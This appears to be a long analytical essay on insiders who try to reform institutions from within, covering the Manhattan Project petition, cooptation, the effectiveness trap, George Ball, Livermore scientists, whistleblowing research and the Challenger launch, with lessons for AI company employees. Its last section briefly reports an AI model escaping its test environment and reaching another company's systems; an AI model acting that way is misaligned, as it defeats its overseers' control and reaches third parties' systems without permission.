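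The petition passed from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson was still in Europe with Truman, and an assistant filed the petition as secret. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), neither man saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves also searched for evidence to punish Szilard. Somebody later sorted the signers into lists of "Important" and "Not Important". Few signers continued in weapons work after the war, because many could not get a security clearance and others did not want to.

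These scientists fail the four-part test because the decision did not change, and it might not have changed even if Truman had read the petition. Their position inside the project helped them less than one might expect. It let them learn of the danger before almost anyone else, but it also prevented them from telling anyone who might have taken their side.

### The Manhattan Project scientists after August 1945

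After Hiroshima the bomb's existence was no longer secret, and the public wanted to hear from the people who had built it. On October 3, 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft. The bill would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many scientists feared that the military would control the commission. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby against the bill when the House committee allowed only one day of hearings. They formed a national federation and won the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters.

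The most senior scientists again sided with the government. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence thought the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, but this time they did not prevail. The committee added a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. In August 1946 Truman instead signed a law sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, which gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission.

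The scientists probably made a real difference, since the army's bill seemed likely to pass before they objected. But they were not the only cause. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *Liminal 1946* that McMahon was a new senator who saw a chance to make his name. The scientists also lost much of the openness they had wanted. In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which damaged the campaign against secrecy. Congress then added strict secrecy rules, with penalties up to death, and a committee to represent the military.

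When the scientists asked to publish their earlier objections, the Franck Report, in support of their campaign, army officials removed several purely political passages. If Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, has read the crossed-out words correctly, one removed sentence warned that early use of the bomb might make other nations regard the United States as a "nascent Germany".

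International control, which Franck's committee had considered most important, failed. Oppenheimer advised on an American plan for it, but the United States would not give up its bombs first, and Stalin would not accept inspections while it kept them. The scientists could help persuade Congress but had no influence over the Soviet government.

### Careers, sponsors and demonstrations

Senior officers' control over careers affected all of these cases except perhaps the church. It made Sims's reform last, because officers who were good at gunnery began to rise in rank. It held McMaster back until Petraeus chaired the board, and it gave the petition's signers a reason to keep quiet. An outsider could therefore judge whether an institution has accepted a reform by looking at how the careers of the people who pressed for it have gone.

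A sponsor outside the chain of command helped in most of the successes, but reformers could not always reach one. Sims wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, while Szilard's petition to President Truman had to go through General Groves, who wanted to stop it. The scientists achieved much more once they could speak to Congress without Groves's permission.

Sims's later career suggests that reformers may need a measurable demonstration as well as a sponsor. He and his allies also wanted to put a senior admiral in charge of the navy's bureaus. He still had President Roosevelt's support, and he now had a better job and a much bigger reputation, but a conference that Roosevelt called in 1908 reached no agreement on the proposal. Unlike gunnery, it could not be tested by counting hits. The lack of a test was not the only obstacle, because the proposal also threatened more people, including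 civilians who feared that the admiral would take over the navy secretary's powers. Congress created a similar post in 1915, inspired by the ideas of Fiske, by then a senior adviser to the navy secretary.

Franck's committee had an even harder problem, because it was predicting an arms race that would take years to develop, and proof could come only after the bomb had been used. It was also asking the government to hold back a weapon, while Sims and Petraeus were offering the Navy and the Army a better chance of winning. Employees who protest against AI companies' military contracts are mostly in the committee's position. A safety researcher who can show a model doing something dangerous in a test is closer to Sims's position, at least if the company's leaders also want to prevent that behavior.

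## How institutions absorb reformers and gain credit from employing them

General Groves kept a petition by dissenting Manhattan Project scientists from reaching the president. Many institutions never need to silence their critics. Some absorb them over time, while others gain legitimacy from employing critics whose views have not changed, because outsiders take the critics' presence as a sign that the institution is fairly safe.

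Absorbing a reformer and gaining credit from employing her can each happen without the other. A safety engineer who has kept all her convictions can still reassure customers, and one who has fully adopted her employer's view may be unknown outside the company.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its local partners

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and revive a poor region of the American South. Private power companies wanted to get rid of it, so it needed local support. It promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, and it left most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.

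Philip Selznick studied the results of this arrangement, which he called cooptation, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). It worked in that the Farm Bureau defended the TVA in Congress. But the agency's farm staff came to side with the colleges and opposed two other federal agencies that the colleges saw as rivals, one of which helped poor farmers. The TVA also gave up a policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs under public ownership.

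So cooptation both protected the institution and changed it. Selznick used "informal cooptation" for sharing real power with a group strong enough to demand it, and "formal cooptation" for sharing only the appearance of power or the chores that go with it. The colleges got real power, while the local farmers' associations that helped run the programme mostly got chores.

*Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA from SUNY Press, puts more weight on conflicts within Roosevelt's New Deal and on ruthless domination. If that is right, some of what looks like a bargain with outsiders may have been one faction inside the agency defeating another.

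The difference between the colleges and the farmers' associations matters most for someone thinking of joining an institution to change it. The colleges existed before the TVA and could have managed without it, and their allies had votes in Congress. A single employee has no such power unless colleagues or an outside group will act with her. Australia's units for rural women were more like the colleges, because the government needed the party that protected them.

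### Michels and the officials of a radical party

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that even people who lead a movement against the existing order end up protecting their own organisation. He had been an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

His argument, first published in 1911 and excerpted in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), starts from the size of such a party. Ten thousand people can't negotiate with an employer or check accounts, so they choose delegates. As the work becomes harder, the party needs delegates who know the law and can speak well. These people are difficult to replace, so they stay for years. At first, local organisers kept their ordinary jobs and received little or nothing for party work. Later they were full-time officials paid by the party,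 and the members saw only summaries of their work.

Michels thought that this process would give even the most revolutionary party a permanent "stamp of conservatism". An official who has spent 20 years building a party's offices, newspapers and funds has a lot to lose if the government bans the party. He may become cautious because he sincerely believes that the cause depends on the party's survival.

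People who had left manual labour for a job in the movement had good reason to keep it. Of the 141 students Michels counted at the party's training school, 52 already worked for the party or the unions, 49 got such work as soon as they finished, and 40 had to return to manual labour. A worker who entered the school without a post therefore had a roughly even chance of getting one. Those who went back to manual labour tended to resent the party.

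Newcomers with different ideas had to wait. In some branches a member who had belonged for eight or ten years still counted as "young". When a separate movement of young socialists appeared, the party's leaders first disapproved of it and then took over its leadership. They set up a central committee with four members from the party executive, four from the unions and four from the young socialists, so the party and the unions together could outvote the young socialists eight to four. In Selznick's terms, this was close to formal cooptation.

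In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, which many readers have taken as proof that Michels was right. But the war was also popular with many ordinary members, so the leaders may have been following them. Michels also chose his examples to support a general law, which a single exception would refute. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes an American printers' union in which two standing parties regularly voted each other out of office. Jacobin, though critical of Michels, accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff. This weaker claim is plausible, and it gives reformers whose salaries depend on the institution reason to worry.

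### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asian policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was entering the Vietnam War. He and several of his colleagues came to doubt the war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), he tried to explain why their doubts had made so little difference.

Part of his explanation is what he called the effectiveness trap. An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, which comes from training, style and connections. Objecting too often damages that reputation, so the official gives way on one issue to have influence on a later one.

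Keeping quiet to preserve influence for later is a trap. Suppose an official has a 10% chance of stopping a bombing plan if she speaks against it. She expects an equally important decision next year, and thinks she has a 30% chance of changing that one if she keeps quiet now but only 15% if she speaks. Speaking now would gain her 10 percentage points and lose her 15, so she waits. Next year she expects another decision to follow, and she waits again for the same reason. Each choice looks reasonable, but an official who always chooses this way never objects to anything.

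Fear for one's career explains only some of this silence. Thomson saw rich and famous men near the end of their careers keep quiet to preserve their connection with power. American diplomats writing about Vietnam had a more specific fear, because they remembered that Senate committees had pilloried predecessors who had reported frankly from China in the 1940s.

Officials who stayed silent did not necessarily agree with the policy either. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the Vietnam War by 1967 but stayed in office and defended it, as he later admitted in a memoir discussed in Carnegie Council's *Lessons in Disaster* (2009). He had helped design the policy, so he was hardly an insider reformer, but his case shows that outsiders can't infer what officials believe from what they defend in public.

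A chance to change the policy did come in 1968, after a communist offensive shook confidence in the war. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, urged President Johnson to wind the war down, and Johnson limited the bombing and sought talks. This is some evidence that a well-placed insider can influence policy. But by then about half a million American troops were in Vietnam, and Thomson and the other leading doubters he named had already left the government.

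Thomson also described a change in how officials thought, himself included. Terms such as "systematic pressure" made the bombing sound like an exercise. In one meeting on targets, an assistant secretary of state said that the orchestration should be mostly violins, with occasional brass. Through 1965 and 1966, Thomson and others kept going by telling themselves that there would be a peace conference within six months. When he left to teach at Harvard, he was shocked to realise that his students could be among the numbers on the planners' charts. His doubts about the policy had been growing since at least early 1965, but he noticed the change in his own thinking only after he left.

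### The tolerated dissenter

Thomson thought that the government neutralised the doubters who did speak by making them feel at home. Thomson's superior called him his "favorite dove", and Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The most important case was George Ball, the under secretary of state, whose colleagues encouraged him to act as devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him every so often to state his case. By Thomson's account, Ball felt that he had fought for what was right, the others felt that they had heard both sides, and the escalation continued.

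Albert Hirschman took up this account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He argued that once everybody knows what the official dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance. The dissenter has also agreed to act as a member of the team, so he has given up his strongest means of influence, the threat to resign in protest. But Hirschman also saw a case for staying. When a powerful state is on a dangerous course, it may help to have some doubters in office when the worst crisis comes, even if they stayed only because they lacked the courage to resign.

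Ball rejected the description, saying in an interview for the Johnson presidential library, published as *Under Secretary George Ball* (Ball, 1971), that there was nothing stylised about his dissent. In the autumn of 1964 he wrote a memorandum of about 75 pages that challenged every assumption behind the war and set out a plan for leaving. He dictated it at home in the middle of the night because he could not use his staff. McNamara treated it "like a poisonous snake". Johnson did not see it until the following January, but then read it twice. Ball went on to write to him every few weeks, and at meetings the president would challenge him on particular pages without looking at the text.

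Ball thought his dissent had "slowed the process". Two or three times, Johnson ended a meeting by agreeing with him and turning down a proposal. Each time, the government went ahead with it anyway a couple of weeks later.

On the four-part test, this counts as brief influence over a few decisions. Ball's objections were real, and by his account the president said he agreed with them. Ball also does well on replacement, since he was the only one of the president's top advisers to argue this way, and another under secretary would probably have said less. Thomson allowed that matters might have got worse faster without Ball. But the account of Johnson's reversals comes from Ball, and he won only a few delays of about two weeks in a war that lasted for years.

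Ball also did the government's ordinary work. In August 1964, after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the administration asked Congress for a resolution giving it broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia. Ball already had doubts about the war, but he spent a lot of time with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee trying to get the resolution through. As a lawyer, he thought it was tidier for the president to have Congress's authority than to rely on implied powers. Congress passed the resolution, and the administration used it as authority for the war. Ball's work on it quite possibly helped the war more than his memoranda hindered it.

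Ball and Thomson can both be right about the role of devil's advocate. Ball's arguments were entirely sincere, but he believed that after a newspaper column revealed that his memorandum existed, the White House spread the story that he was arguing the other side only as a formality. That story would have let his colleagues discount what he said.

He stayed because he always got a hearing, and said he would probably have quit if Johnson had shut him out of meetings. That standard is understandable but easy for an institution to meet, because a president can keep such a critic by giving him an occasional afternoon. A critic who asks instead what the hearings have changed may decide differently about staying.

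### Scientists at the Livermore laboratory

Ball kept his views. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wanted to know how people become comfortable with work that others find appalling. From 1987 he studied scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, and he describes his methods and findings in a talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*. He had no security clearance and could not follow them around at work, so he lived in three homes with laboratory employees, went to their churches and bars, and joined the laboratory's sports league.

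Most of the weapons scientists Gusterson got to know were liberals, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War as students, and about 70% of those he interviewed were active Christians. When he asked why they had taken the job, they talked about teamwork, fast computers and not having to wear a tie. A professor who had trained some of them told him that his kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the ruthlessly competitive ones became professors.

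The weapons scientists Gusterson studied believed that nuclear weapons prevented war and that nobody would ever use the ones they designed. Some thought their work was more ethical than designing napalm, which armies do use. In *Nuclear Rites*, his book based on this research, Gusterson argued that the laboratory turns newcomers into weapons scientists by reshaping their identities. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, he writes that it changes their fears and joys as well as their beliefs and vocabulary. He thought that nuclear tests also served as initiation rituals, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*.

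Scientists repeatedly told Gusterson that he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues did not. In fact, many people were thinking about it, but the laboratory gave them no place to do so together. The surgical trainees whom Katherine Kellogg studied also needed somewhere to meet without opponents before they could act on what many of them privately wanted. When nobody discusses doubts, each doubter may conclude that he is the only one and keep quiet.

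Leaving was also hard. Because the work was secret, scientists who wanted another job might be unable to show an employer what they had done. Gusterson told MIT News that they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. The pay was good too. *At Peace With The Bomb*, whose writer had spent a whole career in the nuclear-weapons establishment, counts jobs at the laboratories among the best available to American scientists and says that most staff regarded deterrence as sufficient justification for their work.

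Gusterson's own views changed as well. He had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco and for years feared dying in a nuclear war. His views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a local school, three years before he moved to Livermore. He had no job at the laboratory to protect. People sometimes change their minds because they hear a good argument or meet a decent opponent, so an outsider who calls every change of mind absorption will sometimes be wrong.

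### Who applies and who quits

An institution can also fill with contented people without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a laboratory hires 100 scientists, half of whom have serious doubts about its work. Over five years, 30 of the doubters and 10 of the others quit. Doubters then make up 20 of the remaining 60 scientists, so their share has fallen from a half to a third. If doubters are also less likely to apply, their share starts lower. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations become more uniform through who is attracted to them, whom they select and who leaves.

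Self-selection and socialization probably both operated at Livermore. The number of liberals and former protesters suggests that the laboratory was not simply hiring people who already loved nuclear weapons. But scientists who are deeply troubled by nuclear weapons rarely apply to build them. Donald King, an administrator who quit Livermore and joined the antinuclear movement, told Gusterson that most employees took the job for the pay and had never thought much about its morality. The laboratory would not have needed to change such employees' views much.

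Gusterson's method can't show how much each process contributed. He found most of his subjects by asking one scientist for the names of others, so he may have met an unusually thoughtful group. He also relied on their memories of what they believed when they joined. A better study would ask recruits about their views on their first day, ask again five years later, and include those who had left. Without such a study, it is hard to say whether reformers who join this kind of institution are likely to be changed by it or merely outnumbered.

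### Bankers tossing coins

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) avoided the problem of selection by running an experiment, reported in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked a random group about their jobs, to make them think of themselves as bankers, and asked the rest about everyday matters such as leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results. Each winning toss could be worth about $20, so participants could gain money by lying.

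Nobody could tell whether a particular person had cheated, but honest reports should average about 50% wins. If people report a fraction *m* of their losing tosses as wins, then

reported share of wins = ½ + ½*m*.

The employees who had answered questions about everyday life reported 51.6% wins, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%, so *m* was about 0.16, meaning that they reported roughly one losing toss in six as a win. The same kind of reminder did not make students or employees in other industries less honest. Cohn and his colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakened the norm of honesty.

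The questions were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to the kind of people who go into banking. This seemed to be strong evidence that a professional role can change conduct, but the bankers all came from one bank, and the result has not held up well elsewhere. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks decide whether to take part in such studies. By 2019 the original result was famous, and a bank that suspected its staff would cheat had good reason to refuse.

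That reply may be correct, but it also means that nobody knows how common the effect is. The original bank may have had an unusually bad culture, or the result may have been partly luck. The experiment also measured the effect of reminding people of their job for a few minutes, while absorption takes years. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that joining an institution corrupts people. The accounts by Thomson and Gusterson are not experiments, but they are better evidence that institutions affect their members because they describe people doing the actual work over several years.

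### Credit for plans that companies did not carry out

The evidence that institutions gain credit from appearances is stronger. Some of the best comes from James Westphal and Edward Zajac, who studied how large American companies responded to pressure from shareholders. Many companies announced plans to tie chief executives' pay more closely to long-term performance, as shareholders wanted, but a substantial number then made little or no use of them. Companies also announced share buybacks, which shareholders usually like, and many bought back few or no shares.

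To see how investors reacted, researchers compare a company's share price after an announcement with what the rest of the market would have led them to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If a company's shares rise by 3% when the market's movement would have predicted 1%, the abnormal return is 2%, and the announcement is a likely cause. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) found that share prices rose in response to the pay plans even at companies that did not carry them out. Companies that had adopted a plan were also less likely to make more consequential reforms afterwards, apparently because adopting the plan had relieved the pressure to do so.

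Investors might have been sensible to pay something for a promise, even if only 60% of companies keep theirs, because nobody knows on the day of an announcement which companies will. But investors should become warier as broken promises accumulate. In *The Social Construction of Market Value* (2004), Zajac and Westphal found no such learning with buybacks. The market reacted more favourably as more companies adopted the plans, even as evidence grew that many did not follow through.

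These were professional investors with money at stake. A journalist or legislator who hears that a company has appointed a head of safety usually has less time to check and loses less by being wrong.

### Judges and compliance structures

Courts have more power than investors to look inside a company, since they can demand documents and question witnesses, but judges often accept appearances. American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s by creating anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and special offices, although the laws mostly did not specify what a compliant employer should have in place. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a sample of federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999.

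An employer's complaint procedure could influence a judge at three levels. The judge might mention it, treat it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or defer to it, which meant accepting its existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the employee suing had little power, and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

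The second condition matters for judging institutions in general. People rely most on visible structures when what they care about is hardest to see, and a company's real attitude to danger is very hard to see.

### From plans and procedures to people

None of these studies measured what a company gains by employing a known critic. They concern pay plans, buybacks and complaint procedures, so applying their findings to people is an extrapolation. It is reasonable for titles and teams, which are formal structures much like the ones the judges accepted, but less certain for an individual with her own reputation.

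Thomson provides more direct evidence. As opposition to the Vietnam War grew, the White House used its own doubters for public relations because they were best able to soothe doubting intellectuals. One colleague, who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three quarters of his time at work drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and academics. The doubters were ordered to keep such critics away from the busy policy-makers, most of whom had no doubts. In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

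This shows that officials believed doubters could reassure the public and assigned them accordingly, but it doesn't show that the delegations were reassured, and the protests kept growing.

Outsiders can at least work out how much credit an institution deserves for hiring a critic. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a company is careful or careless. Careful companies hire a well-known critic 80% of the time, and careless ones do so 60% of the time because it looks good. The chance that a company which has hired one is careful is

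0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

That is only slightly better than the original 50%. If careless companies hired critics just as often, the hire would be no evidence that the company is careful. The critic's later silence is further evidence only if she would probably have complained at a careless company. It adds very little evidence if her contract forbids complaints or she has fallen into the effectiveness trap.

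Managers can be reassured in the same way as outsiders, as in the organisational licensing that may have made some banks' risk officers counterproductive.

### How insiders can expose or close the gap

Unlike a pay plan, a critic can tell people when the institution is not doing what it promised. She knows more about the gap between policy and practice than any investor or judge, and the reputation that made her presence reassuring also makes her complaint damaging. A company therefore takes a risk when it hires well-known critics for show, and that risk should worry careful companies less than careless ones. This is the best argument for giving an institution some credit for employing critics, provided they are free to speak.

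Insiders hired for show can also close the gap between an institution's stated policy and its practice. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a new budgeting procedure largely for show. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who knew how to operate the procedure, and these people also believed in it. Eventually enough of them had joined and risen in rank to get their way, and the agency began to follow the procedure in earnest. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and this agency did not have to give up revenue to follow the procedure.

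The public often learns of insiders' doubts late. Thomson published his account in April 1968, about two years after he left the government. Ball left at the end of September 1966, almost two years after he wrote his first long memorandum against the Vietnam War. While they were in government, both knew how serious the doubts were, but the public mostly heard from people who had none.

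## Whistleblowing: what it achieves and what it costs

Insiders who are unwilling to wait until they leave to speak out can become whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. They may go to someone inside the organisation, a regulator, or a journalist who can tell the public.

Reporting internally carries the least legal risk, but it leaves the decision with people who may have caused the problem. A regulator can demand documents and impose fines, though usually only if someone has broken the law. Telling the public can work when the employer and the regulator have both ignored a warning, but it has the least legal protection.

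Most research on whistleblowing is about fraud. It is useful for judging AI companies mainly because it covers hundreds of cases and thousands of people, while only a few cases are on record at the labs.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Of the 152 cases that the companies' own leadership had not revealed, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7%.

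Someone other than an employee therefore exposed about five in six of the frauds. The study credited whoever started the process, who was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, it credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warning. However, employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, so their true share could be higher than 17%.

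Money seems to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, people who sue on the government's behalf can keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees have a better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and his colleagues accounted for each industry's level of regulation and layers of management. Weak lawsuits were also less common in healthcare, so the rewards do not appear to have attracted many false accusations.

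The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, protected employees who reported fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Act had any effect, but their data ended only two years after it passed, so they could have missed a small or slow effect.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied the effect of rewards using something close to a natural experiment. Three American appeals courts, at different times, issued rulings that improved whistleblowers' chances of a large payment, but only in the districts under each court. Whistleblowers then filed 6.9% more lawsuits in those districts than elsewhere. The Justice Department investigated their claims for longer, and slightly more of the cases ended in a settlement. Employees were no less likely to have told their company first, although critics of rewards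 had predicted they would go straight to the government.

### Internal hotlines

American public companies have had to provide an internal reporting system since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million reports from the largest provider of these systems. Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them.

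*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an earlier summary by the same researchers, reports that companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Stubben and Welch think that all companies have problems, and that a busy hotline lets managers fix them before they reach court.

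That is plausible, but the data do not prove it. A company with fair managers may receive many reports because employees trust it, and face few lawsuits because it treats people well. The hotline could then be a sign of good management and contribute little itself. This explanation fits the finding that companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less.

Most of the reports were also unrelated to public danger. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% concerned workplace safety, and under 1% concerned accounting, which was the reason the law had required the systems. A company can often settle a harassment complaint without changing its products. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a hotline would help an employee who wants to stop a profitable release.

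### What regulators do with a whistleblower's help

*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,133 cases that American authorities brought between 1978 and 2012 against companies that had misstated their finances. Whistleblowers were involved in 145 of them. In those cases, the company's penalties were on average $77 million higher and employees' prison sentences almost 22 months longer than in the other cases, after controlling for factors such as how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

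Employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Still, the published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), which used only cases since 2002, also found higher penalties and longer sentences when a whistleblower was involved. It found that regulators began proceedings sooner in those cases.

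Both versions include only cases that the authorities pursued, so they can't show how often regulators ignore a good report. In one such case, a man reported his suspicions about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to the SEC five times over nine years, and by his account nobody listened until it was too late.

### How often employers retaliate

Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In 17 of the frauds that employees exposed, Dyck and his colleagues knew the employee's name. In 82% of these cases, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given very different duties. Many told journalists that they would not do it again.

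Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group, using court records of employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. By these employees' accounts, only 21% of cases involved no retaliation, and employers fired the whistleblower in more than a third. Companies mostly ignored the problem and opened an internal investigation in 6% of cases.

Surveys of ordinary employees give lower figures. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2023 global survey, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, according to Jaeger. The American figure had doubled from 22% in 2013 to 44% in the organisation's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* found that in both 1992 and 2010, about a third of federal employees who thought someone had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals.

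| Source | People counted | Share who said they suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | 79% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023 | Employees worldwide who reported misconduct | 46% |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board | Federal employees identified as a source | About 33% |

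The way people enter these samples probably explains much of the difference. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem to their managers and 300 suffer retaliation. Of those 300, 40% then sue or go to the press, while only 5% of the other 700 do, because most of them are satisfied or have given up. The public then knows of 155 whistleblowers, of whom 120, or 77%, suffered retaliation, compared with 30% of everyone who reported a problem.

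Samples of known whistleblowers can also understate the danger. As Dyck and his colleagues point out, people who speak up are those who expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. Someone with a large mortgage and a vindictive manager may foresee retaliation and keep quiet. Surveys of current staff also miss people who have already been fired. So the 82% figure is probably too high as a forecast for someone about to raise a concern with a manager, but the lower figures may be too low for someone who has so far stayed silent out of fear.

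Whistleblowers seem to lose less in the long term than the stories suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers later had incomes about 7% to 9% lower, or up to $6,500 a year, though the researchers estimated income from people's neighbourhoods. Of 89 whistleblowers whose careers they could follow online, 52% moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left. The average expected reward was about $140,000, which would make up for roughly 21 years of lost income. Whistleblowers who report a danger instead of a fraud usually can't expect such a reward.

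Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined the results of 26 samples covering 18,781 people. They found that the whistleblower's circumstances at work might best predict retaliation. Someone thinking of reporting a danger may therefore learn more from how their employer treated the last person to do so than from the strength of their own case. The factors studied were also more closely linked to people's intention to report wrongdoing than to actual reporting, so a company survey in which most staff say they would speak up is weak evidence that they will.

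### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and he had found that hot gas could leak past them. In a July 1985 memo, he warned the company's vice president for engineering that a failed joint could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. The company set up a team to work on the seals, but Boisjoly complained that it got too little support.

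On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night before the launch of the shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. Their company, Thiokol, first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch without the engineers' agreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

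Boisjoly was right, but the engineers could have made a much stronger case with data that already existed that night. They had shown NASA only the flights on which seals were damaged, and one of those had taken place at 75°F, so the link with cold looked doubtful. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below.

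On the four-part test, Boisjoly and his colleagues changed their company's recommendation for less than an evening. They had hardly any time to appeal to anyone else, and NASA, the obvious authority to approach, was the customer pressing for a launch. Boisjoly had far more influence afterwards, when he gave the commission his memos and testified about the argument. His evidence helped show that the decision to launch was at fault as well as the seal.

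He said that managers and colleagues then shut him out, and he left the company within months. He sued Morton Thiokol under the False Claims Act, but a court dismissed the case. Allan McDonald, a more senior engineer who had also opposed the launch and testified, lost his position. After members of Congress threatened the company's government contracts, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. McDonald, like the women's units that survived in Australia, had a powerful ally outside the institution.

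### Dangers that are legal, uncertain and confidential

An employee at an AI company can face a difficulty that a witness to fraud does not, because the danger they want to report may break no law. In a recent example from *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an OpenAI model escaped from its environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal law that covers warnings of danger applies only to government employees. Protection for private employees generally depends on the type of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct.

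The danger is also often a matter of probability. Suppose a researcher correctly thinks that releasing a certain model carries a 2% risk of a disaster. If 50 researchers give equally well-founded warnings about 50 such models and the companies ignore them all, about 49 of the releases will cause no disaster, and almost all the researchers will look like alarmists. Boisjoly's warning was also about a probability, but events confirmed it within a day. A law that protects anyone with a reasonable belief helps, because a court can then consider what the employee knew at the time instead of what happened later.

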